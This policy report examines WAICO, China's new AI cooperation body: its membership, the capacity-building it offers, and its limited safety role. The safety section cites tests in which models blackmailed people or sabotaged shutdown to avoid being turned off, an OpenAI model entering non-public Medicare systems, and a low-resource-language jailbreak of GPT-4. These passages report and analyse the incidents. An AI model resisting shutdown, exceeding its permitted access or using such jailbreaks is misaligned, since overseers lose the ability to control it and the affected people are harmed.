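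Several other governments gave reasons that would fit almost any technology agreement. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry says that joining reflects a growing commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. Two state media reports, Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026) and Vientiane Times' *Laos becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*, explain Cambodia's and Laos's signatures in nearly the same words.

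Pakistan's reasons are about as general. *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member* (Ijaz, 2026), a report for the Pakistani channel ARY News, described the decision as a way to promote international cooperation and global governance.

Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) emphasizes exchanges of technology, joint research and less unequal access to AI. These are poor evidence of what Brazil's government wanted, because they are WAICO's general aims and China set up Forum Macao to trade with Portuguese-speaking countries. Brazil's earlier diplomacy is a better guide. Under its chairmanship in July 2025, the BRICS leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. Joining WAICO is consistent with the call for fair access, but less so with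 the call for UN-centred governance.

Chinese state media carried much of the members' praise. Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese-language media, describes how Xinhua used the summit to amplify China's message about the Global South, quoting Airlangga among others. Guests at a ceremony seldom criticize their host, so the praise is weak evidence of how much any government will do for the organization.

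Hárs suggests that Ethiopia and Kenya owe China so much for large infrastructure projects that they "had little choice" but to sign. He cites no evidence of pressure, and debt is a poor predictor of who joined. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and has not joined. Hárs argues more plausibly that good economic relations made it easy for Serbia, where China has invested heavily, to say yes.

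### The United States

The United States has not joined. In December 2025 it launched its own group, Pax Silica, with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Starr counted 24 members in July 2026, and TNW counted 25 signatories of the group's declaration a month later.

The best evidence of Washington's attitude to WAICO is a draft State Department letter, which the department had not sent when TNW described it in August. It was written for the 35 countries that in June signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate American declaration. In it, officials warned against "duplicative initiatives" and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated and named neither China nor WAICO. TNW has little doubt that WAICO is the target, and the timing supports this, but an unsent draft may not reflect settled policy.

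TNW also writes that the letter is meant to end the overlap between the two groups. Of the countries Starr lists, only Kazakhstan is in both. The rest had already chosen one group or neither. In Latin America, for example, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama are in Pax Silica, and none has signed the WAICO agreement. The letter would therefore matter mainly to governments that might join a second group later, and to any WAICO members among the 35 signatories of the June statement.

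Rivalry with China explains the American absence better than Washington's hostility to AI regulation, which is the reason Hárs gives. The United States would be joining an organization that its main competitor in AI proposed and hosts, and whose founding diplomacy included complaints about American export controls, though without naming them. American officials did argue at a UN meeting in July that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, as The Next Web reported, but WAICO has no publicly known power to regulate anyone, so a dislike of regulation is a weak reason to stay out.

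### Europe, Japan and South Korea

No member of the European Union has signed. The EU itself is in Pax Silica, as are Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden. Hárs argues that the EU's approach to AI is probably incompatible with WAICO's, because the EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and European governments base their approach on human rights, which the statements about WAICO do not mention. He has a point about values, but his legal argument is weaker, because WAICO's known functions would not require members to change their AI laws.

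Georgia's example casts doubt on this argument. In 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the human-rights treaty that Hárs has in mind, and two weeks after his article appeared it signed the WAICO agreement. Georgia and Serbia are both candidates for EU membership, and neither government seems to have seen a legal obstacle, so EU members have more likely stayed out for political reasons.

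Britain, Japan and South Korea were all founders of Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence, and joining a Chinese organization in the same field would cause diplomatic problems. This is an inference from their alliances, not an explanation from their governments.

### India and the Gulf states

India is the most important developing country outside WAICO. Its more than 1.4 billion people would have raised the members' share of the world's population to well over half. Hárs offers two explanations for its absence. Pakistan joined, and Pakistan's use of Chinese weapons in its last armed conflict with India revived Indian hostility to China. India also tends to follow European digital regulation, adapting it to local needs.

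Pakistan's membership can't fully explain India's absence, because India sits with both Pakistan and China in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The argument about European regulation has the same weakness for India as for the EU. A third possibility is that India sees itself as a leader of the Global South and has little to gain by joining as one of 38 founding members of China's organization. India's membership in Pax Silica shows that it is willing to join an AI group led by another power if the terms suit it.

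The Gulf monarchies are split. Oman signed on the first day, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are in Pax Silica, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain are on neither list. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia need American chips for the very large data centres they are building, so both have a reason to avoid antagonising the US government. Oman has no comparable programme and risks less by joining. Iran cannot legally buy those chips.

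### Southeast Asia and the guests who did not sign

China and the United States are competing most openly for members in Southeast Asia. *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), published by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes pressure from Washington to join Pax Silica and from Beijing to join WAICO. Dylan Loh, who teaches foreign policy at the university, said the major powers had applied such pressure before but were now "much more prepared to do so publicly".

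So far China has more signatures in Southeast Asia than the United States. The Philippines and Singapore are in Pax Silica, while Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam are in WAICO. Hárs attributes the Philippines' absence to its dispute with China over the South China Sea. But Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei also have claims there that conflict with China's, and all three signed. The Philippines' defence treaty with the United States, which those three lack, probably matters more.

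Thailand is in neither group, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference. According to Caixin Global's summary, he wanted AI to help fight online fraud, scams and human trafficking, and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. Hárs finds Thailand's absence puzzling because its relations with China are very good. Thailand may already get the cooperation it wants directly from China and see no hurry to join.

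It is hard to say how many other governments considered the plan but did not join. The Shanghai Municipal Government's figure of 102 official delegations includes both countries and international organizations, and some delegations could have come only for the trade fair. Guterres, the most prominent guest, said in Shanghai that every nation needed "a seat at the table" in governing AI, but Hárs points out that he did not explicitly endorse WAICO. As UN secretary-general he could hardly have done so, since the United States and most of the other absentees are UN members.

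## What does it offer developing countries?

As of early December 2026, WAICO had no known aid programme of its own. China offers developing countries training, software and some equipment, and several of these offers are older than the proposal for WAICO. Chinese officials now present them together with the organization. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described WAICO as part of China's efforts to carry out its 2024 capacity-building plan, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

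### The gap between rich and poor countries

Computing power is very unevenly spread. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had large data centres specialized for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the centres that other organizations could use for AI work. A country without such a centre can rent capacity over the internet, but it pays in foreign currency and sends its data abroad.

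The gap in use is smaller but growing. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 percent in the Global South. The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months. Microsoft bases these estimates largely on data from its own products, so they may miss some use of Chinese apps.

Skills are harder to measure, but many people in the poorest countries have had no chance to acquire them. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that 94 percent of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries.

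At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, researchers from developing countries named more specific problems, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). Chuor Porchourng of the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology cited missing infrastructure, cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of quickly producing good local content. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who leads an AI research group at a Senegalese university, wanted to first improve developing countries' ability to negotiate. A government that can't judge what a supplier is selling may sign a bad contract even if the offer looks generous.

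### What China has promised and delivered

Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in September 2024. Lingua Sinica describes it as a ten-point programme in five areas: digital infrastructure, models and their applications, skills, data, and safety. One of its few numerical commitments was to hold ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

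In July 2026, Xi promised larger numbers in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the speech in which he announced WAICO. He made two promises for the next five years besides the 5,000 training places. All three appear below beside what China had already delivered.

| Offer | Delivered | Announced in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | About 150 people on five known courses, May 2025 to September 2026 | 5,000 places over five years |
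| AI weather warnings (MAZU) | Installed in seven countries by April 2026 | Use in 30 countries within five years |
| Regional AI application centres | A centre for the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has a director | Centres with six regional groups |
| Computing power | Mostly commercial projects by Chinese companies | "More inclusive" computing services, with no quantity |
| Money | No total known | No sum given |

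The courses so far have been small. The foreign ministry's second workshop, in Beijing in May 2025, had 37 participants from 35 countries, according to China Daily (2025). The third, in Shanghai that October, had 38 participants from 21 countries, according to Yao's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), a survey from Fudan University. A two-week course in April 2026 had 21 participants from 12 countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). Harbin Institute of Technology trained about 20 people over 15 days. Representatives from 37 countries attended a workshop at Peking University in September 2026.

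If each of those 37 countries sent one person, the five courses reached about 150 people in 16 months. China has probably held others, but the programme would still have to grow a great deal to provide the 1,000 places a year that Xi promised. The courses are also too short to train engineers, though an official can learn in a week what questions to ask about an AI system.

Xi promised the 5,000 places to developing countries and did not reserve any for WAICO members. If the other 37 founding members received all of them, each would get about 27 a year.

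Chinese companies sometimes promise more than the government does. Yao writes that Huawei agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, while Chinese institutions helped train a first group of 125 teachers in Colombia. Neither Peru nor Colombia belongs to WAICO.

MAZU, the weather system, has gone further than most of the other projects. China's meteorological service developed it to warn of several kinds of natural hazard. By April 2026, more than 40 countries were using it through the cloud, in addition to the seven with installations, according to Yao. Xi's target of 30 countries presumably refers to fuller installations, since cloud use had already passed that number. China handed over a second version of the system to Djibouti during the July conference, Xinhua reported. Neither Djibouti nor the Solomon Islands, one of the first seven countries with an installation, has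 joined WAICO, so countries evidently don't have to be members to receive the system.

The regional centres are to serve ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Xi did not say where they would be, who would pay for them or how they would work with WAICO.

China has made few firm commitments on computing power. The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a plan for AI cooperation on the day of Xi's speech. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists eight areas, including data, computing power and talent, but gives no quantities. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) adds that China wants to build platforms for industrial cooperation and "trustworthy" channels for moving data across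 borders in selected sectors.

Most of the computing centres in Yao's survey are commercial projects. Tencent, for example, announced that it would invest more than $150 million in cloud services and technology in Saudi Arabia, a rich country outside WAICO. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes computing power as a real constraint on them, and this shortage may be why China offers models and courses more readily than hardware.

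WAICO's offer is hard to judge because China has given no budget figure. A poorer member can't tell whether the organization will pay for a data centre or only for a study visit. Brazil's government, by comparison, has set out a plan to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI over four years.

### The progress report and Guo's remarks

China released a progress report on the 2024 plan in October 2026 at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and international organizations attended (Hu, 2026, *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*). According to Xinhua, the progress report reviews two years of results and cases. Its main principle is to start with access to technology and aim for independent development. China wants to reach that goal by responding to demand, keeping technology open and supplying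 models, data and skilled people together.

The official summary includes no totals for people trained, money spent or computing power supplied. The principle is still a useful test because it requires more than access. A country that uses a Chinese chatbot has access, but it becomes more independent only if its own people can adapt or replace the system.

When a journalist asked about the report on 26 October, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that global governance could become fairer only if the countries of the Global South grew more capable together, and called AI a "litmus test" for global governance. He also said China supports respect for every country's digital sovereignty, meaning a state's claim to decide for itself how digital technology is built, used and regulated on its territory.

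Guo then went further, saying that every country "has the right to possess the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to the English version in People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). In the softer Chinese wording, all countries "should obtain" these capabilities. Guo did not specify in either version what the capabilities are or who has a duty to provide them. Chips, electricity and trained engineers would be the obvious candidates, and guaranteeing all three to every country would be very expensive.

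Digital sovereignty also protects governments more directly than it protects their citizens. A state can invoke it to keep hospital records from a foreign company, but also to decide what a chatbot may tell people about an election. Guo did not distinguish between these uses.

### What a country can do with a downloaded model

Open-weight models are the most useful thing China already supplies in large quantities. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without sending questions or data to the company. Local engineers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on their own examples, such as medical advice in a local language.

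According to CGTN (2026), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that 41 percent of its language-model downloads over the previous year were of models developed in China. Yao writes that Alibaba had published more than 400 models in its Qwen series by February 2026, and that other developers had made over 200,000 variants of them. However, download counts are a poor measure of how much developing countries benefit, because one developer or automated system can download the same model many times, and the figures do not show which countries the downloads came from.

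A Ugandan team built the Sunflower model on Qwen 3, a Chinese model, to cover 31 of the country's languages for use in health care, education and public administration. Uganda hasn't joined WAICO, and the team could use Qwen's weights without a treaty or a Chinese partner.

A downloaded model still needs hardware. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters times the size of each, so a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 64 gigabytes. Engineers can compress the parameters to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. This reduces the memory needed to about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. Running it takes a server with several specialized chips, and a service for millions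 of people would take many such servers.

It also needs reliable power, and roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Fine-tuning works poorly for languages with little good text. Companies that publish weights usually keep their training data private, so a government can't rebuild the model or check everything that went into it.

Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, claimed in August that models developed with Chinese support had overcome the shortage of electronic text in less common languages. He called their performance "excellent" but gave no test results (Sun, 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*).

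China gains from this openness too. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, told DW that China supports open models to compete with the United States and hopes to win support in the Global South. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models need less computing power, so Chinese factories can adopt AI widely and collect valuable industrial data even without the best chips. If so, Chinese companies would have reasons to publish weights even if China's foreign aid policy changed, which makes the supply more dependable for developing countries.

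The supply of open Chinese models could still shrink. Leaders of Chinese AI labs told Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to close their models, but press reports indicated that Beijing was considering limits on exports of the most advanced ones. A country would keep any model it had already downloaded, but at the current pace of progress that model would be out of date within months.

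### A national model for Laos

Laos, one of WAICO's original signatories, is an example of what Chinese help can look like. On 23 February 2025, the Chinese region of Guangxi and Laos agreed to set up an AI innovation cooperation centre, the first of its kind between China and an ASEAN country. Lingua Sinica's *China and Laos Build AI Innovation Cooperation Center* describes it as a way to carry out the 2024 Action Plan. Guangxi also promised to help ASEAN countries build "independent and controllable" AI, according to Xinhua Silk Road.

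The centre plans to develop computing infrastructure, a Lao-language model and versions of the model for particular industries. Lao is a sensible choice because big AI companies would make little profit from a language with only a few million speakers.

It is unclear how far the model has got. Yao writes both that the national model, LaoAI, was officially released in September 2025 and that it is still being developed. The Lao government presented the project in Vientiane on 14 October 2025, with the ALO Technology Group and the China-Lao Information Communication Centre leading it. The Star's *Laos launches pioneering national AI system to fuel digital economy* (2025) describes the project at that point as a plan to develop the country's first large AI system. An early version may have come out in September, with more work to follow. There are no public figures on how many people use it.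 Researchers have built a Lao-language test called LaoBench, but Chinese and Lao officials have not published a comparison with foreign models.

Laos gets help from South Korea as well as China. South Korea's aid agency is giving $9.9 million for a centre to train civil servants in digital skills between 2025 and 2029, according to Tourism Laos' *Lao Language to Be Integrated into New AI System for Greater Fluency* (2025). Vientiane Times reported that South Korea also supported the Lao Digital Park, a centre for start-ups and research. The training centre has a published budget, so Lao citizens can check it more easily than the Chinese project.

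Laos also depends on China for power transmission. A company majority-owned by China Southern Power Grid operates the country's high-voltage network, so even a data centre full of American chips would rely on a Chinese-controlled company for electricity. WAICO did not help start the model project, which began 17 months before the signing. It could still help by bringing in other members that need models for small languages, or by publishing independent tests of the results.

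### Does the help create dependence?

Critics worry that countries accepting Chinese AI will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, adopt China's technical standards and import its rules on speech. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether members will have a real choice of standards or end up using Chinese-led ones by default. It points out that most members have limited technical capacity and so would find it hard to propose alternatives.

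Yao shares part of this concern, although his survey otherwise praises Chinese cooperation. He warns against creating "new forms of technological dependency" and argues that buying equipment, giving access to platforms and running short courses are not enough. Much of what China has delivered so far is in those three categories.

Open weights let users switch to another developer's model. The best evidence for this is Singapore's national AI programme, which built its model for Southeast Asian languages on Meta's Llama, then built a new version on Alibaba's Qwen. A team that can replace an American model with a Chinese one can also do the reverse. WAICO members can also start from American weights, as Kazakhstan and Indonesia have done. A country with capable engineers therefore has a real choice of model.

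Hardware and cloud services are harder to replace. In Cambodia, the company ByteDC offers government departments, banks and regulators a "sovereign" cloud that runs on Huawei's software. The data stays in Cambodia, but ByteDC needs Huawei for updates and repairs, and moving a bank's systems to another cloud can take years. Malaysia's Skyvast Cloud combines Chinese chips with models from DeepSeek, which is also Chinese. Malaysia as a whole depends less on China, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run data centres there.

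The evidence about content is firmer. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, but the effects of training a model to comply can remain in its published weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese official narratives it considered misleading about four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre is part of a rival government, but independent users have also found that these models avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, even when run outside China.

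Engineers can change this behaviour. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions on about 300 subjects the original tended to avoid. A ministry without Perplexity's staff and computers would probably use the model as it came and might not notice what it left out. Some governments may not want to change the behaviour.

Open weights therefore reduce dependence most for countries that already have engineers and computing power, and least for the poorest members. This supports Ndiaye's case for teaching governments to negotiate. Governments could ask for maintenance manuals, data they can move to another supplier and staff trained to run the system without Chinese help. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Hu in Xiong'an that communities should control their data locally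 and share in the value it creates.

### The American and UN offers

The United States has its own plan to supply AI to other countries. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data storage, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. In February 2026 the White House added a Tech Corps to send volunteers with technical skills abroad through the Peace Corps.

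The American package includes large numbers of the most advanced chips, which are what China finds hardest to supply. But it is an export programme, so a poor country still has to find a way to pay, and a package in which every layer is American creates the same risk of dependence as a Chinese one. American companies also publish open-weight models, but their strongest models are closed, and customers use them through a service that the company can withdraw. WAICO members Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba cannot choose the American package because of US sanctions and export controls.

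Most other governments can combine the two, at least technically. A country could run Qwen on Nvidia chips in a data centre with American financing. This would become politically difficult if Washington made its help conditional on avoiding Chinese technology. Yao argues that China should never require partners to cut ties with other suppliers, but this is a scholar's recommendation, not a term of any known Chinese contract.

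The UN offers less technology and has no products to sell. It supports the Global AI Capacity Development Network, which links universities and training institutions in different regions. An African group working with the network has about 40 member institutions and has trained teachers from 11 countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The centre, based at Fudan University, is a founding member of the network, so China is helping to build what the UN offers as well as its own programme.

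Money is the UN's main difficulty. In a July 2025 report on voluntary funding, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that countries without help might only consume AI designed elsewhere or supply resources for it. The UN's *Objective 5.7*, a public tracker of its commitments, listed meetings with partners on the report's proposals for the last months of 2025. In February 2026 Guterres called for a global AI fund of $3 billion. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in Shanghai that AI-related investment worldwide was approaching $1 trillion that year, so the fund would equal about 0.3 percent of it.

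## Could it make advanced AI safer?

WAICO could help its members test AI systems and warn each other when something goes wrong. It could do much less about the dangers of the most capable models, which might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or might escape human control. American companies build the strongest models, and the United States is not a member. WAICO also has no known power to inspect an AI developer, even in China.

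### What "safe" means in Chinese official usage

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protecting against attackers). Officials also use it when discussing threats to the political order. A Chinese "AI safety" measure may therefore concern a leaked database, a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party, or a model that helps someone build a weapon.

Companies deal most often with the rules on content. In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on how to comply with the country's rules for generative AI. It lists 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers they sample must be acceptable. A model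 could score well on this test and still be very useful to someone attacking a power grid.

Chinese officials also worry about losing control of AI. In a September 2024 framework, the same committee warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. The Fudan researcher Yao discusses deception by AI models at length, citing tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 percent of scenarios when threatened with shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 percent of runs. He wants governments to agree on red lines against losing control of highly autonomous systems, misjudgments by autonomous weapons and AI attacks on critical infrastructure.

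WAICO's founding agreement aims for "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, which could cover all of this. The public summaries don't define this aim or mention any duty attached to it, so a government could claim to be pursuing it by censoring chatbots. But because safety is part of WAICO's stated purpose, its Council could probably start a safety programme without amending the treaty.

### The safety provisions of the Action Plan

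China's most detailed list of international safety measures is in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from that year's Shanghai conference. Safety is the tenth of its 13 points, and several other points touch on it. The plan calls on "all parties" to act but is not binding. It doesn't mention WAICO, so the last column of the table is a judgment about what WAICO could do if its members agreed.

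| Provision | What it would take | Could WAICO do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Experts and published evidence | Yes, though a UN scientific panel already does similar work |
| Testing and evaluation | Test questions, computers and skilled staff | Yes for open-weight models; closed models need the company's consent |
| Sharing information and responding to emergencies | Contact points and an agreed definition of an incident | Yes, among members |
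| Common standards | Agreement among governments, companies and standards bodies | In a supporting role |
| Mutual recognition of safety assessments | Trust in other countries' laboratories | Possibly, but many members would first need laboratories |
| Tracing the misuse of AI services | National laws and company records | Only by advising governments |

The plan supports the standards work of the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. WAICO could help its poorer members take part in that work, which would be cheaper than writing rival standards.

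Mutual recognition means one country accepts another's test results. The plan lists it under capacity-building, and it would save small countries a lot of money. But if the tests followed Chinese practice, a single certificate could cover both a model's resistance to misuse by hackers and its political obedience, so members would need separate results for each.

The plan also calls for "categorized and tiered" management, in which riskier systems face stricter rules, but sets no threshold for the strictest tier. It does not require anyone to stop training or releasing a model that fails a test.

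### Xi's remarks on risk

Xi announced WAICO in a speech on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's English report on the speech doesn't quote him on any particular danger. It includes only a general point, attributed to speakers at the event, that humanity is grappling with security and ethical challenges. The report is short, so it is a poor guide to how much weight Xi gave to risk.

Xi has raised AI safety directly with Trump, whose country is the only one with AI companies ahead of China's. At the White House in September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). He repeated the call in Shenzhen in November and asked the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

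### What a safety body would need

To reduce the risks of the most capable models, an international body would need members that host the leading developers, because only those governments have legal authority over those companies. It would also need access to the models before release. Testers learn most when a company switches off the safeguards, because they can then measure what the model can do if someone gets around its refusals. They also need access to models that a company uses only internally.

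The body would have to hire people who understand these systems as well as the developers do, and AI companies pay such people extremely well. It would also need a way to check compliance, or a company could submit one model for testing and secretly train another.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has all four in its own field.

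| Requirement | WAICO, early December 2026 | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Members that host the technology | China, but not the United States | Nearly all countries with nuclear industries |
| Access | None known | Inspectors visit sites and measure material |
| Technical staff | None announced | About 2,500 staff, with the agency's own laboratories |
| Checking compliance | No known procedure | Inspections, with breaches reported to the UN Security Council |

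Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare the records with what they find and leave cameras and seals between visits. They look for missing amounts large enough to matter, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Most countries have also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, in some cases at two hours' notice.

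The agency cannot force a government to comply, so its inspections mainly give other countries warning. Its board can report a breach to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes, and no amount of software could serve as a threshold the way eight kilograms of plutonium does. Chips are easier to track because they are scarce and because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. An AI inspectorate would probably count chips and check what companies had used them for. China has not publicly offered to let WAICO inspect its data centres, and WAICO could not enter American ones.

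The IAEA's history is a more encouraging comparison for WAICO than the IAEA's present powers. The agency's statute took effect in 1957, but it got its broadest inspection duties from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force 13 years later. It also began with a strong development mission, and it still helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. An organization that puts development first can therefore take on serious safety work later.

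Under the nuclear system, countries accept inspections in exchange for access to peaceful technology. China could offer a similar bargain through WAICO by giving computing power and training to members that test their systems. But countries can currently get Chinese models and training without joining, so WAICO has little to bargain with. The IAEA also included both the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, whereas a bargain between China and countries that mostly don't build advanced models would leave out the main source of the risk.

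### Where WAICO could help

WAICO could realistically test AI models in neglected languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University found in 2023 that translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-4 79 percent of the time. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but they still test far more in English and Chinese than in Lao or Swahili. People in WAICO's member countries speak hundreds of languages, and many of these countries use Chinese open-weight models. The members could build shared tests and report the failures to developers.

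Shared rules for reporting incidents would also be useful. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese company's model entered a Zambian ministry's systems in the same way, the ministry would need to know whom to call and what the company had to tell it. WAICO could settle both in advance, though it could not have helped Australia, because neither Australia nor the United States is a member.

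WAICO could contribute most by providing a forum that includes China's developers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can train away the safeguards, so testing before release is the best chance to catch a dangerous ability. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so better testing by a few of them would reduce risks well beyond WAICO's members. Yao thinks that testing methods, risk frameworks and incident reports are good places to start international cooperation because they are less politically sensitive than most AI policy.

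But China could already order these tests under its own law. WAICO would add something only if foreign governments could see the results, or if customers in 37 other countries pressed the companies to do better. Either would require the secretariat to be willing to publish bad results for its host country's products.

WAICO's priority on development makes it less likely to make advanced AI safer, because most members have more urgent worries than a model that escapes control. China is not alone in putting development first. Yao argues that Western policy also gives safety less weight than it used to, and points to the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026, where governments turned towards investment and innovation.

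### The US-Chinese talks

The Chinese and American governments, whose countries matter most for advanced AI, held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but did not agree on a second. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, so both governments have reason to attend but also to reveal little.

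In September, the US and Chinese governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue, set up a communication channel for incidents, and meet again in November (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

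On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an experimental Chinese model broke into an American network by accident, the Pentagon would have to decide within hours whether to believe Beijing's explanation. *Before the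 first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact before an emergency.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global AI regulation but told NBC News that both leaders saw at least minimal guardrails as positive. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026).

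The next day, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. Under the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and under the second, no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second is much weaker because it would let an AI system choose individual targets once a commander had approved the campaign. Even the first might achieve little, since Yao notes that in many such systems the human only gives formal approval. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

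It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the summit. Mistrust remains high, and the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The talks have produced no known inspections or limits on models, so their formal achievements are little greater than WAICO's. But they matter more than WAICO because the two governments could impose safety rules on nearly all the leading developers if they ever agreed on any.

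### The network of AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, already do much of the technical work that WAICO would have to learn. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes. China was not among them. The members have run joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

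The British and American institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release under voluntary agreements. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The network therefore has the access and expertise that WAICO lacks. Like WAICO, however, it has no inspection powers, and a company can refuse to cooperate.

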